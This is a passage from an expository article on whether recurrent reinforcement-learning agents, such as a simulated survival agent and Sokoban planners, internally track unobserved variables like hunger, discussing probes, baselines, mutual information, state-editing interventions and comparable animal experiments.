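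Another control tests whether a probe is only tracking elapsed time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states of a language model, taken from a written chain of reasoning, will lead to success when patched into the model. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position in the chain. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which leaves position as informative as before. All 50 probes at the relevant layers outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

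To apply the same idea to hunger, the experimenter groups all steps by the number of steps since the last filling meal and shuffles hunger only within each group. Seven steps after a meal, an animal that has only rested has a hunger of 0.35, and one that has run twice has 0.55. A clock that counts only steps since the meal has the same value for both, so it predicts true hunger no better than shuffled hunger. If a probe does better on true hunger, the improvement must come from information about runs.

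### Mutual information

Fitting a probe means choosing the kind of relationship to look for. Mutual information avoids that choice. For two variables with a finite number of values,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Each term compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. The total is zero only when the variables are independent, and no invertible recoding of either one changes it. If hunger's 21 levels were equally common, an output that determined hunger exactly would share $\log_2 21 = 4.39$ bits with it, whether the output was hunger itself, its square or a scrambled version.

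Suppose instead that an output equaled the distance between hunger and 0.5. It would be high at both ends of the scale and low in the middle, so its correlation with hunger would be zero. Its mutual information with hunger would be 3.44 bits, more than three quarters of the maximum. Mutual information therefore reflects a strong relationship that correlation misses. But the output would be the same for an animal that has just eaten and one about to starve. Mutual information gives no extra weight to the missing bit, which is whether hunger is above or below 0.5, even though that bit matters most for survival.

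For the large recurrent states of real agents, nobody can compute the sum directly. Lambrechts and colleagues estimate it with a second neural network, which receives pairs of a recurrent state and a belief. Some pairs belong together and others are mismatched. The network learns a score $T$ that is high for true pairs and low for mismatched ones, by maximising the right-hand side of

$$I \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\bigl[e^{T}\bigr]$$

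where $I$ is now in natural units instead of bits. Because the right-hand side never exceeds the true value, a poorly trained scoring network understates the information present. And like a flexible probe, the measure can't distinguish a network that has computed hunger from one that has merely kept the record from which hunger follows. The list of the last 20 events would score the full 4.39 bits once the animal had eaten.

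### Random networks that remember

That list of events is an invented example, but random recurrent networks come surprisingly close to it. Wang and colleagues explain how. Their frozen networks performed nearly as well as trained ones on the memory benchmark mentioned earlier. They used two kinds of recurrent unit, the GRU and a linear unit, each 256 numbers wide. In the agents with linear units, freezing left about 330,000 of 860,000 weights to train.

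The linear unit shows most clearly why random weights can hold a history. Its state is

$$z_t = \Lambda z_{t-1} + B x_t = B x_t + \Lambda B x_{t-1} + \Lambda^2 B x_{t-2} + \dots$$

where $x_t$ is the input and $\Lambda$ multiplies each number in the state by its own factor, smaller than 1 in size. Every past input is still there, fainter the longer ago it came. A number with a factor of 0.99 retains 37 per cent of an input after 100 steps, and one with a factor of 0.9 retains practically nothing. Since different numbers fade at different rates, a trained layer that compares them can work out what happened and roughly when. No one had to teach the recurrent part what to remember.

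To measure how long such traces last, Wang and colleagues gave agents a single cue of 0 or 1 at the first step and asked for it at the end. Agents with frozen linear units always answered correctly after delays of up to 256 steps, and those with trained linear units after delays of up to 512. Agents with a GRU, whether frozen or trained, always answered correctly after delays of up to 128 steps. Even 128 steps is longer than a typical life in the survival task.

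Agents with frozen recurrent units also did well at control. When either the positions or the speeds of a simulated robot's joints were withheld, agents with frozen linear units earned 95 per cent of the return of those with trained ones, and agents with frozen GRUs earned 92 per cent. On four games played from images, frozen linear units scored 0.694 and trained ones scored 0.624. The layers that read the recurrent state contributed a good deal. When Wang and colleagues also froze the small mixing layer after each recurrent unit, the average score on the memory benchmark fell from 0.464 to 0.392 for linear units and from 0.386 to 0.341 for GRUs.

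These averages overstate the case a little, because some tasks in the benchmark barely test memory. In a card-guessing task called HigherLower, agents with no memory scored about 0.50, as did all the other agents. Freezing noticeably lowered scores on other tasks. On the hardest version of balancing a pole without seeing its speed, the trained GRU scored 1.00 and the frozen one scored 0.70.

The most telling results for hunger come from earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite. Agents with frozen LSTMs learned to time intervals, but agents with other frozen networks failed at three tasks that required counting or accumulating evidence, at least under that study's training method. The counter tracks time since a meal, which is an interval, while true hunger is a total in which some events count three times as much as others. However, one of the four games involved recalling counts, and frozen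 agents did about as well on it as trained ones in the end.

A frozen linear network would also handle a filling meal poorly. The meal should cancel the effect of everything before it, but the linear update fades every earlier input at the same rate whether or not the animal eats, so the rests and runs from before the meal remain in the state. Only a nonlinear layer that reads the state can discount them, and in a probing experiment that layer may be the probe.

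When a probe recovers hunger from a trained agent, its score should be compared with that of the same probe on the same network with its random starting weights, run through the same episodes. Only the difference between the two scores can be attributed to training on reward.

A small difference in probe accuracy between trained and untrained networks doesn't prove that training did nothing. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6 per cent accuracy from the second layer of ELMo and 96.3 per cent from an untrained network given the same word features. Yet selectivity was 31.4 points for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. The untrained network mostly preserved the identity of each word, from which the probe could predict its part of speech. An untrained network can similarly preserve a record of events from which a probe can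 decode hunger, so the trained and untrained networks may score alike for different reasons.

### Why M1's two numbers are less exposed

Cho and colleagues measured hunger and sickness in M1 without fitting a probe. They compared each output directly with one variable, so no flexible model could have added up rests and runs after training. The only fitting comes from the correlation, which in effect allows each episode its own scale and offset. This gives the match some leeway, but two adjustable numbers per episode aren't enough to do that addition.

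M1's outputs also can't store a record of events. The recurrent part has two inner layers of 64 units, but their activity doesn't carry over to the next step, so the two numbers are the only information from the past that can influence a choice. In a larger agent, a probe might find a quantity that plays no part in the agent's choices.

An untrained recurrent part would still be a useful baseline, because it might not score zero. With random weights, its output would depend mostly on the latest picture and action. If eating prey happened to lower the first output, that output would be low whenever hunger had just fallen to 0, so the two would correlate somewhat. Since eating could equally raise the output, the experimenter should average over many sets of random weights and also report the best of them.

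### A convincing test

An experimenter who wanted to settle what M1's outputs track could proceed as follows.

1. Train at least ten agents from different random weights, and run each through 200 episodes. Report the correlation within episodes, the pooled correlation and the absolute error, with the spread across both episodes and agents. Give the error separately for steps at which hunger or sickness is above 0.7.
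2. Compute the same scores for simple rivals on the same episodes: the steps since the last filling meal, the steps since birth, an untrained recurrent part and the true values from another episode.
3. Feed the recurrent part scripted histories in which the rivals and the truth disagree, such as twelve rests and four runs after a filling meal. For sickness, use histories of equal length with different numbers of runs.
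4. Overwrite the estimate in the middle of an episode and see whether the agent's choices change as B1's do when it receives the same values as its true hunger and sickness.

The third step gives the most information for the effort it takes. If the first output ended near 0.60 on both scripts, counting steps could not explain it. If it ended much lower after the four runs, M1 would have learned something closer to a meal timer, however high its correlation over 200 ordinary lives.

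## Other recurrent agents that track what they cannot see

M1 carries only two numbers from step to step, and its case is favourable because its history determines hunger and sickness exactly. Other researchers have looked for similar tracking in networks with dozens or hundreds of recurrent units, sometimes in environments where even a perfect memory would not be enough to determine the unobserved variables.

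The general idea is older than the KAIST experiment, although Cho and colleagues claim to be the first to report such a result. In 2017, Katsunari Shibata listed abilities that networks acquire through reward, including image recognition, memory and prediction, in *Functions that Emerge through End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. The list draws on about twenty years of work by Shibata's group. The KAIST experiment's narrower contribution was to compare a network's outputs directly with variables of the body that the network could not observe.

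### Finding the way down a corridor

Lambrechts and colleagues trained agents in a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees a sign that shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor. The cells in between all look the same. At the junction, the correct turn earns a reward of 4. The wrong turn earns −0.1, as does bumping into a wall anywhere in the maze. As it walks down the corridor, the agent therefore can't observe the direction on the sign or its own position.

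The agents learned Q-values with one of five types of recurrent unit, including the LSTM and the GRU. At intervals during training, Lambrechts and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the recurrent state and the belief. If moves always succeed, the belief is a single state, as it is for M1. A corridor of length 50 has 51 cells and two possible treasure locations, so there are 102 states. An agent that walks straight to the treasure visits them equally often, and the most its recurrent state can share with the belief is

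$$\log_2 102 = 6.67 \text{ bits}$$

The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. In a corridor twice as long, they reached about 7.0 out of 7.66.

This is far more information than an agent needs to find the treasure. It could walk right until it sees the junction and then follow the sign, which takes one bit of memory. The other 5.67 bits describe its position, which helps the network predict Q-values because the discount factor of 0.98 makes the treasure worth less from further away. The correct turn at the junction is worth 4, while the best action at the start is worth $4 \times 0.98^{50}$, or 1.46. A network that didn't track how far the agent had walked could not predict both values correctly.

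No network with fewer than 5 bits reached the maximum return in the shorter maze. A hand-written policy would need only one bit, so the threshold must reflect how these networks learn.

However, a step counter would provide the same information as a sense of position. An agent that always walks right is in cell 20 after 20 steps, so a step count and a memory of the sign together provide all 6.67 bits. The meal timer that correlates with hunger at 0.96 poses the same problem. To distinguish a step count from a sense of position, an experimenter has to make the agent move in ways it normally wouldn't.

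Lambrechts and colleagues tested agents with GRUs by replacing a growing share of their actions with random ones. In the maze, a random action is a move to the right half the time and each of the other three moves a sixth of the time. Ignoring the walls, 90 such moves take the agent 30 cells forward on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 cells, so counting steps would give only a rough estimate of position. The networks' information about the belief still rose during training even when every action was random, though it was lower with more randomness. The networks evidently learned something that works on unfamiliar histories, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from adding up moves and how much from counting steps.

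### When the history leaves doubt

Unlike M1, the agent in the study's other environments cannot work out the unobserved variables exactly. In one version of the maze, each move has a 30 per cent chance of being replaced by a move in a random direction. In another environment, the agent has to climb a mountain by following its ridges. It observes only its altitude, with a typical error of 0.1, and its reward at each step is its true altitude relative to the summit.

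Each step on the mountain covers a distance of 0.1, with a random error of about 0.05. The route to the summit takes around 30 steps, and the errors add up to about $0.05\sqrt{30} = 0.27$ in each direction, or nearly three steps. An agent that only added up its own moves would be off by that much, so it also has to use the altitude readings to correct itself. In a harder version, the agent starts facing north, south, east or west without knowing which. It can find out only by moving and comparing the change in altitude with the change it would expect for each direction.

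The belief on the mountain is a distribution over a continuous space and cannot be computed exactly. Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a particle filter, which keeps a large set of guesses about the agent's state. At each step, the filter moves every guess according to the action, with some random error, and weights it by how well it fits the new altitude reading. It then draws the next set of guesses in proportion to these weights, so poor guesses disappear.

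In all five environments, agents with more information about the belief tended to earn a higher return:

| Environment | Correlation of information with return | Correlation of their ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Maze of length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Maze of length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Maze of length 50 with random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain, known direction | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

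These figures combine measurements from different stages of training, which weakens them as evidence. Return and information both rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither depended on the other. Comparing different recurrent units at the same stage avoids this problem. The LSTM learned the mazes poorly and also had less information about the belief than the other units. On the mountain with an unknown direction, the two units with the lowest returns again had the least information. But a unit that is hard to train could do badly on both measures for that reason alone.

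Later theory suggests that the amount of information at the end of training is weaker evidence of learning than its increase during training. Zhao and colleagues built a linear memory that can identify the environment's state with almost no error if the state transitions are nearly deterministic. They wrote the memory's update rule by hand, and the memory worked well as input to an agent learning a small game. A large final amount of information in an easy maze might therefore owe little to learning, as with the frozen networks of Wang and colleagues.

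### What happens to variables that do not matter

An earlier section described a hypothetical version of the survival task with an added useless variable that followed the slant of the handwritten digits. Lambrechts and colleagues ran a similar experiment, adding either one or four variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the maze, the mountain or the reward. The agent received a noisy reading of each variable at every step, so it could have kept a running estimate of them if that had been useful.

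In agents with GRUs, information about the relevant variables rose during training and information about the irrelevant ones fell. Both trends continued long after the agent had learned to reach the treasure reliably. The fall probably happens because an untrained network mixes all its inputs into its recurrent state. Any irrelevant readings that affect the Q-values add random error, which training reduces.

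With four irrelevant variables added, the recurrent state still contained more information about them than about the maze. Four independent random walks contain far more information than a position in a corridor, so even a faint trace of them can amount to many bits. A probe might therefore find an irrelevant variable in a well-trained agent, and a researcher could not tell from the size of the signal whether the variable was useful to the agent.

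Only the bistable recurrent cell, which was designed to hold memories for a long time, did not lose information about the irrelevant variables in the maze. When there were four irrelevant variables, it also failed to gain information about the relevant ones, and its return stayed low. On the mountain, all five types of unit behaved like the GRU. Networks trained on reward therefore often discard irrelevant information, but whether they do depends on the network and the task.

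### Waiting for a reward that may not come

The networks of Hennig and colleagues only learn to predict reward and choose no actions, which makes it possible to compare them with animals that learned the same task. A mouse smells an odour and receives a drop of liquid between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. The drop always comes in one version of the task, while in another the experimenters leave it out on 10 per cent of trials without any signal.

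This small change reverses what a late drop means. If the drop always comes, it becomes more and more expected as the remaining possible times run out, so a late drop is hardly a surprise. If it sometimes doesn't come, a long wait suggests that it has been left out. Write $q$ for the probability that a drop, if there is one, would already have arrived. After a wait without a drop,

$$P(\text{no drop on this trial}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,(1-q)}$$

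The probability rises from 0.10 to 0.18 when $q$ is 0.5 and to 0.53 when $q$ is 0.9. A drop that arrives after that is surprising.

Dopamine neurons in mice respond to reward roughly in proportion to how unexpected it is. They responded less to later drops in the version of the task where the drop always came, and more in the version where it sometimes didn't. Hennig and colleagues found both patterns in their networks' prediction errors, the gaps between older and newer guesses about future reward. After training, these errors were nearly identical to those of a model given the exact beliefs, even though the networks had received only the odours and rewards.

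Matching errors show that the networks predicted reward as well as if they had known the beliefs, but not that the networks represented those beliefs, and two recurrent units were enough for accurate predictions. A linear probe isn't conclusive either, because it recovers much of the belief from an untrained network. With 50 units, it explained 38 per cent of the variation in the belief before training on the simpler version and 61 per cent afterwards.

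Hennig and colleagues therefore also examined how the recurrent state changes over time. They gave a network a single odour or reward, then no further input, and measured how long its state took to return to rest. In the simulation, which runs in steps of 0.2 seconds, the last possible reward comes 14 steps after the odour, while the next odour can come 10 steps after a reward. A network that tracks the phases of the task should therefore take longer to return to rest after an odour than after a reward.

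Every trained network did so and the untrained ones did not, whatever their size, even when they were too small for a probe to recover the belief well. Networks trained on the version where drops were sometimes missing went back to rest soon after the last possible moment for a drop. Those trained without missing drops took longer, since nothing in their training had penalised them for continuing to wait.

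A third task required memory across trials. The drop size was either 1 or 10 microlitres and could change only every five trials, with no signal of the current size. Between trials, the recurrent state settled in one region after small drops and in another after large ones. The two states stayed apart through pauses as long as any in the training data, but drifted back together if the pause went on long enough. The networks thus remembered the unobserved size for about as long as the task required.

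Analysing how a network's activity changes over time has an advantage over probing it, because a probe can construct a variable from separate traces of the past, but it can't cause the network to retain an odour for 14 steps and a reward for 10.

Other agents have learned to track the time of day. In *Emergence of Adaptive Circadian Rhythms in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Labash and colleagues trained agents to forage in an environment with a regular day-night cycle. The agents developed an internal rhythm, like a body clock, that continued without the external signal and adjusted without further training when the cycle shifted. Time of day is easier to track than hunger because it advances at the same rate whatever the agent does, while hunger depends on how much the animal runs and what it eats.

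### A useful variable that reward did not teach

ForageWorld is the simulated world closest in subject to the survival task. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) had agents search for cows and lakes on a 96-by-96 grid while avoiding predators. An agent has levels of food, water, energy and health, and dies if its health runs out. It earns a reward of 0.5 per step if all four levels are above half their maximum and 0.3 if one is below.

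The agent's input includes all four levels at every step, so hunger is not an unobserved variable here. The agent cannot observe its position on the grid or anything outside the 9-by-11-square window around it. It needs memory, since agents without a recurrent network did much worse and often got trapped in small loops.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the agent's past and future positions from the 512 numbers in its recurrent state. The probes did better than chance for up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, and they also worked in arenas with different layouts.

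But these agents learned their position from an extra training target rather than from reward. A separate output of the network was trained to predict how far the agent was from its starting point, using the true distance. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this target, the probes did no better than chance.

The agents without the target also did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. Knowing their position would evidently have helped them, but 3 billion steps of training on reward did not give them a representation of it that a linear probe could read. This is a counterexample to the idea that an agent will learn to track any variable that would improve its return. The agents may still have had some nonlinear or local sense of place, and the way they moved hardly changed.

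The contrast with the T-shaped maze may be due to how much position affects the next few predictions. In the maze, position almost entirely determines the Q-values. In ForageWorld, much of the expected reward depends on things the agent can see, such as its food level or a nearby predator, so an error about position would affect the predictions less. Training also processes experience in stretches of 64 steps, while a competent agent survives for thousands of steps. As a result, training probably can't carry a correction back far enough to teach the network to add up its movements over a long journey.

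The predictions of future position may not be a sign of planning, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues take them as one. Every agent starts at the centre of the arena and often returns there. If a probe can detect that an agent is now far to the north, it can predict that the agent came from the south and will probably go back that way. The probe could make both predictions from the agent's present position and general habits, even if the agent had no plan and no memory of its route.

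The agents' choices are better evidence of memory because they depend on past observations. In 7,978 decisions about which food patch to revisit, the agents preferred patches they had visited recently and those where they had seen more cows, and tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. However, these agents were trained with the extra target, so their preferences don't show what agents would learn from reward alone.

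### Changing the recurrent state

All the evidence so far comes from observing the recurrent state, but a probe can find a variable there that the agent's choices don't depend on. An experimenter can test whether the choices depend on a variable by changing only the value that the recurrent state represents for it and checking whether the agent behaves as though the new value were true.

Two studies probed recurrent agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board, so the environment has no unobserved variables. The probes instead look for what the agent will do later, which isn't in its input.

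Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent whose recurrent state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. For each square, one linear probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Both could also predict "never". These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the recurrent state contained information about future moves that was not easy to read from the current view.

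For the intervention, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the recurrent state at the squares along the short route, which makes the state look as though the agent will not go there. They also added the weights for a direction at the start of the long route, which makes it look as though the agent will go that way.

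These edits made the agent walk the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. Random edits of about the same size did so in 28 to 34 per cent. When the choice was about where to push a box, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent for the real edits and 4 to 32 per cent for the random ones. The random edits are an essential control because disturbing a network can by itself change the agent's usual route.

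Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used the same idea on a similar agent but made the smallest edit that would change the probe's answer. If $h$ is the recurrent state and $p$ the probe's weights, the edited state is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

where $\alpha$ is the score the probe should give. Suppose the probe's score $h \cdot p$ is −1 and the target is 2. The edit then moves the state along $p$ just far enough to raise the score by 3. If the score is already above 2, it changes nothing. Taufeeque and colleagues had found that adding a fixed amount every time made the agent act at random.

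The researchers compared how well each probe predicted the agent's behaviour with how well edits based on it controlled that behaviour. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 100. Because some edits would have made the puzzle unsolvable, they also counted how often at least one of the available alternatives worked.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1) | Edits that worked, average | At least one alternative worked |
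|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target gets the next box | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A probe predicted fairly accurately which box the agent would move next, but editing that information rarely changed which box it moved. The directions of the boxes were only somewhat easier to read, yet editing them was far more effective. The accuracy scores alone gave little reason to expect this difference.

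Editing the agent's state to change its own direction worked in at least 90 per cent of cases for Bush and colleagues and 7 per cent for Taufeeque and colleagues, but they used different kinds of puzzle. Bush and colleagues designed puzzles in which both routes led to a solution and the boxes did not affect the choice. Taufeeque and colleagues used ordinary puzzles, where the agent's path mostly follows from where the boxes have to go. In a simple puzzle with two equally good paths, their edits did determine which one the agent took. The agent appears to use its planned path mainly when its plan for the boxes does not already determine where it goes.

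This also shows why a failed edit is hard to interpret. The agent may not use the information, or may use it only in certain situations. The network may also store it in several places, so that editing one copy has little effect. A successful edit has fewer possible explanations, particularly if the agent acts exactly as it should for the new value and a random edit of the same size doesn't have that effect.

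M1 would be easier to edit than either Sokoban agent because it has no other copies of its estimate to interfere. An edit should also last longer, because M1 cannot see its hunger and so has no observation to correct a false estimate. The Sokoban agent can still see the board. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing after four steps on a nearly empty board, the agent soon abandoned the imposed route for a simpler one. If an experimenter changed M1's hunger estimate from 0.20 to 0.60, and M1 adds up its hunger correctly, it should overestimate its hunger by 0.40 until its next filling meal. Until then it should accept rotten food that it would otherwise have refused, and after the meal it should behave normally again. The same edit to its sickness estimate should go on affecting its choices long after the meal.

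## Whether the tracked quantity is a need

M1's first output tracks a variable that Cho and colleagues call hunger, but the simulation would run the same way if the variable had another name. Whether the variable is a need depends on what "need" means. The word can mean a level in the body that raises the risk of death, or a state that changes what an animal values and does, as thirst makes it go out of its way for water. It can also mean a felt lack, like the ache of an empty stomach.

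### Lethal levels and motivating states

Hunger is lethal in the survival task because the rules make death certain when it reaches 1.0. This is a property of the simulated body, whichever network controls it, so hunger can kill B2 even though B2 has no information about its hunger.

A state can also motivate an agent without being lethal. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026), Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues simulate an agent with three needs. It can die of hunger or thirst. Its breath runs down while it stands on water, which makes staying there less attractive, but running out of breath never kills it.

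Cho and colleagues found that the choices of M1 and B1 changed with the levels of hunger and sickness, while B2's hardly did. This is the evidence that hunger motivates M1. B2 serves as a control, because its choices would also have shifted if hungry animals merely tended to meet different objects.

The analysis doesn't show that M1 responds to hunger itself. High hunger usually comes long after a meal, so an agent that only tracked the time since its last meal would also act differently in the two groups.

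M1's design allows a stronger conclusion about the estimate. Its final network has only the picture's numbers $c_t$ and the estimate $e_t$ to go by:

$$Q_{\text{M1}} = g(c_t, e_t, a), \qquad Q_{\text{B2}} = g'(c_t, a)$$

If $e_t$ never changed, M1 would have to choose from the picture alone, as B2 does. M1 lives about twice as long as B2, so the extra steps must come from information that reaches the final network through the estimate, including the starting values. M1 must therefore use at least one of its two numbers.

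The argument applies to the two outputs together, so it would still hold if M1 lived long because of the sickness output and ignored the hunger output. It also doesn't show that a higher hunger output makes M1 more inclined to eat.

A tracked state can influence an agent only partially. In a study by Sokoloski and colleagues, satiety affected what recurrent foraging agents valued, but they didn't learn to wait before eating when they were nearly full. Agents that received satiety as an input did learn to wait, and they spent more than twice as much time standing still as agents without that input.

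### Overwriting the estimate

The edit described earlier, which changes M1's hunger estimate but not its true hunger, would directly test whether the tracked quantity is a need. Cho and colleagues did not report such a test.

The experimenter needs a situation in which hunger should change the choice. Rotten food is a better test than prey, which M1 may eat at any level of hunger. Suppose true hunger is 0.20, sickness is 0.25, and M1 leaves a piece of rotten food alone. The experimenter returns the simulation to the same moment, replaces the first number of the estimate with 0.60 and lets M1 choose again. The experimenter then compares M1's choice with that of B1, which can receive 0.60 directly as its hunger.

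If B1 and the edited M1 both eat, the first number functions as hunger in M1's decisions. If M1 instead switches to another action, such as running, the number affects behaviour but doesn't function as hunger, at least at that level. This might happen if, for example, M1 uses a different scale above 0.5, where its final network never received true values.

If M1 still leaves the food, the Q-values show why. The edit may have raised the value of eating, but not enough to change the choice. If instead the Q-values barely change for any picture or any level of the first number, M1 isn't using that number. The number would still have a correlation of 0.98 with hunger, but it wouldn't help M1 survive, and M1's advantage over B2 would have to come from the second number.

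The reverse edit, setting the estimate to 0.05 in an animal whose true hunger is 0.80, would have a more dramatic effect. If M1 relies on the estimate, it should pass up rotten food that could save it. After four rests, its true hunger reaches 1.0 and it dies, with its estimate at only 0.25.

The experimenter also needs to check that M1 isn't just reacting to an unusual input, by adding 0.40 to the sickness number instead, which would raise it from 0.25 to 0.65. Eating rotten food would then appear to bring sickness to 0.90, so M1 should be even less likely to eat. If M1 ate after either edit, the increase in the hunger number would not explain the first result.

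Neuroscientists have similarly made mice eat voraciously within minutes by using light to activate about 800 hunger-related neurons. Well-fed mice also eat voraciously when the stimulation comes before the food is available, and the effect lasts for tens of minutes.

Unlike M1, mice seem to keep a separate record of the body's actual condition. Livneh, Sugden and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex*, found that slow changes in insular cortex activity reflect hunger and thirst independently of both the mouse's behaviour and its hunger and thirst neurons. A mouse can therefore have one signal that drives it to eat and another that reflects whether it needs food, whereas M1 has only its estimate for both purposes.

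A successful overwrite would show that a number has the right effect on a choice, but not that M1 feels hungry. Cho and colleagues measured the agent's outputs, actions and lifespan, none of which is evidence for or against M1 feeling anything.

### Present hunger and future hunger

M1 estimates only its current hunger, but it can still prepare for the future. If it eats rotten food at a hunger of 0.60, it acts before it is at any risk of starving, which begins above 0.70. Its Q-values make this possible, but they don't contain a separate prediction of when hunger will become dangerous.

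Hayes distinguishes reactive regulation, which restores a variable after it has moved, from allostatic regulation, which prepares for a need before it arises. By this standard, M1's behaviour can be allostatic even though its estimate describes only the present. Hayes also found that the early activity of foraging agents predicted later success, with a score of up to 0.80, where guessing gives 0.5. But success depends on much besides energy, so this prediction isn't a forecast of a need.

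Livneh and colleagues found something like a forecast in mouse insular cortex, where food and water cues briefly shifted activity towards the pattern of a future, satisfied state. M1 would gain little from an equivalent, because its present condition and the object in view already determine its prospects. A forecast would become more useful if an experimenter added a signal that prey is about to become scarce. Two animals with a hunger of 0.30 would then need to act differently if only one had received the signal, so the present hunger level alone would no longer be enough to determine the right action.

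### Agents with imperfect readings of their bodies

The agents of Grimbly and colleagues estimate their needs and also look ahead. They are on a 36-square grid, and their food and water levels start at 5 and fall by 1 per step. At each step, the agent receives a noisy reading of each need. In the basic version, a reading is correct 65 per cent of the time and otherwise shows one of the five wrong levels at random. A reading of 2 is about nine times as likely when the true level is 2 as when it is any other given level.

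A second version shifts accuracy towards whichever need the agent estimates to be most urgent. That reading becomes correct 90 per cent of the time, while the others drop to about 57 per cent. These agents survived 41 per cent of 60-step episodes, compared with 20 per cent for agents whose readings were all equally accurate. Agents that shifted accuracy towards their *least* urgent need did worse than those with equal accuracy, so the benefit came from directing accuracy to the right need.

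Grimbly and colleagues then let the more accurate readings improve the agent's estimates but withheld the change in accuracy from the part that plans its actions. This removed about half the benefit. Their experiment is closer to an overwrite test than Cho and colleagues' sorting of choices, because it changes one link between the readings and the action and measures the effect on survival.

But the designers gave the agents much of what M1 had to learn, including the rules by which the body changes and a built-in preference for being full. The planner uses those rules to compare sequences of three actions. With five actions available, there are 125 such sequences. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) uses a similar agent with three needs, which receives the rules for its body and movements and learns only how its readings relate to its needs. *Continuous Time Continuous Space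 Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) assumes that the agent knows how far each internal variable is from its ideal value, so even estimation is unnecessary.

### Rats that want salt for the first time

M1 learned to respond to hunger over many simulated lives, some of which ended in starvation. Rats can respond to a lack of salt the first time they experience it, which is hard to explain by learning from reward alone.

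Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats that had never lacked salt. A lever appeared with a sound, and then a tube delivered water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting. They soon learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing.

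After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever at its first appearance, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers didn't increase, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Once their salt levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, though they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the deficiency.

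*A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* reports a similar effect with places instead of levers. Rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. When they could later enter both compartments, which then held no liquid, salt-deprived rats preferred the salt-water compartment and normal rats preferred the plain-water one. The rats switched preferences when their conditions were reversed.

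An agent that relied only on values learned from experience would have avoided the salt lever, since everything that had followed it was unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge therefore propose that the brain adjusts a learned value to the body's current state. Leaving later events aside, their formula is

$$\text{value now} = r + \log \kappa$$

where $r$ is the learned value and $\kappa$ represents the current state. If $r$ is −2 and $\kappa$ is 1, the value stays at −2. If salt deficiency raises $\kappa$ to 20, the value becomes about +1. The formula leaves open how the brain determines which cues to revalue. Since the sugar lever became no more attractive, the adjustment must somehow be specific to salt.

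Steven Byrnes, who writes about the neuroscience of motivation, proposes in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) that one part of the brain learns that the lever means salt is coming, and makes that prediction whether or not the rat needs salt. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem then evaluate the prediction based on the body's current state. On this account, the rat has to learn what the lever predicts, but not that salt is good when its body is short of it.

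Other experiments show that such innate knowledge doesn't always affect behaviour. Byrnes discusses work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. Byrnes suggests that timing explains much of the difference from the salt experiment. The salt arrived as soon as its lever withdrew, while the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a container and open a flap. On this account, the prediction that reaches the innate circuits fades quickly with delay and distraction.

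M1 has no separate innate circuit of this kind. Suppose it had trained only in lives where hunger never rose above 0.40. Rotten food would have brought sickness and little benefit, so M1 would have learned a low Q-value for eating it. If its hunger then reached 0.90 for the first time, the same food could save its life, but no past correction would have reflected this. M1 might still eat the food through lucky extrapolation.

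The contrast is weaker if one compares M1's training with evolution, as Cho and colleagues do. The 12 rats had never lacked salt, but many of their ancestors had, and those that responded badly left fewer descendants. M1's many lives would then correspond to the history of the species rather than the life of one rat.

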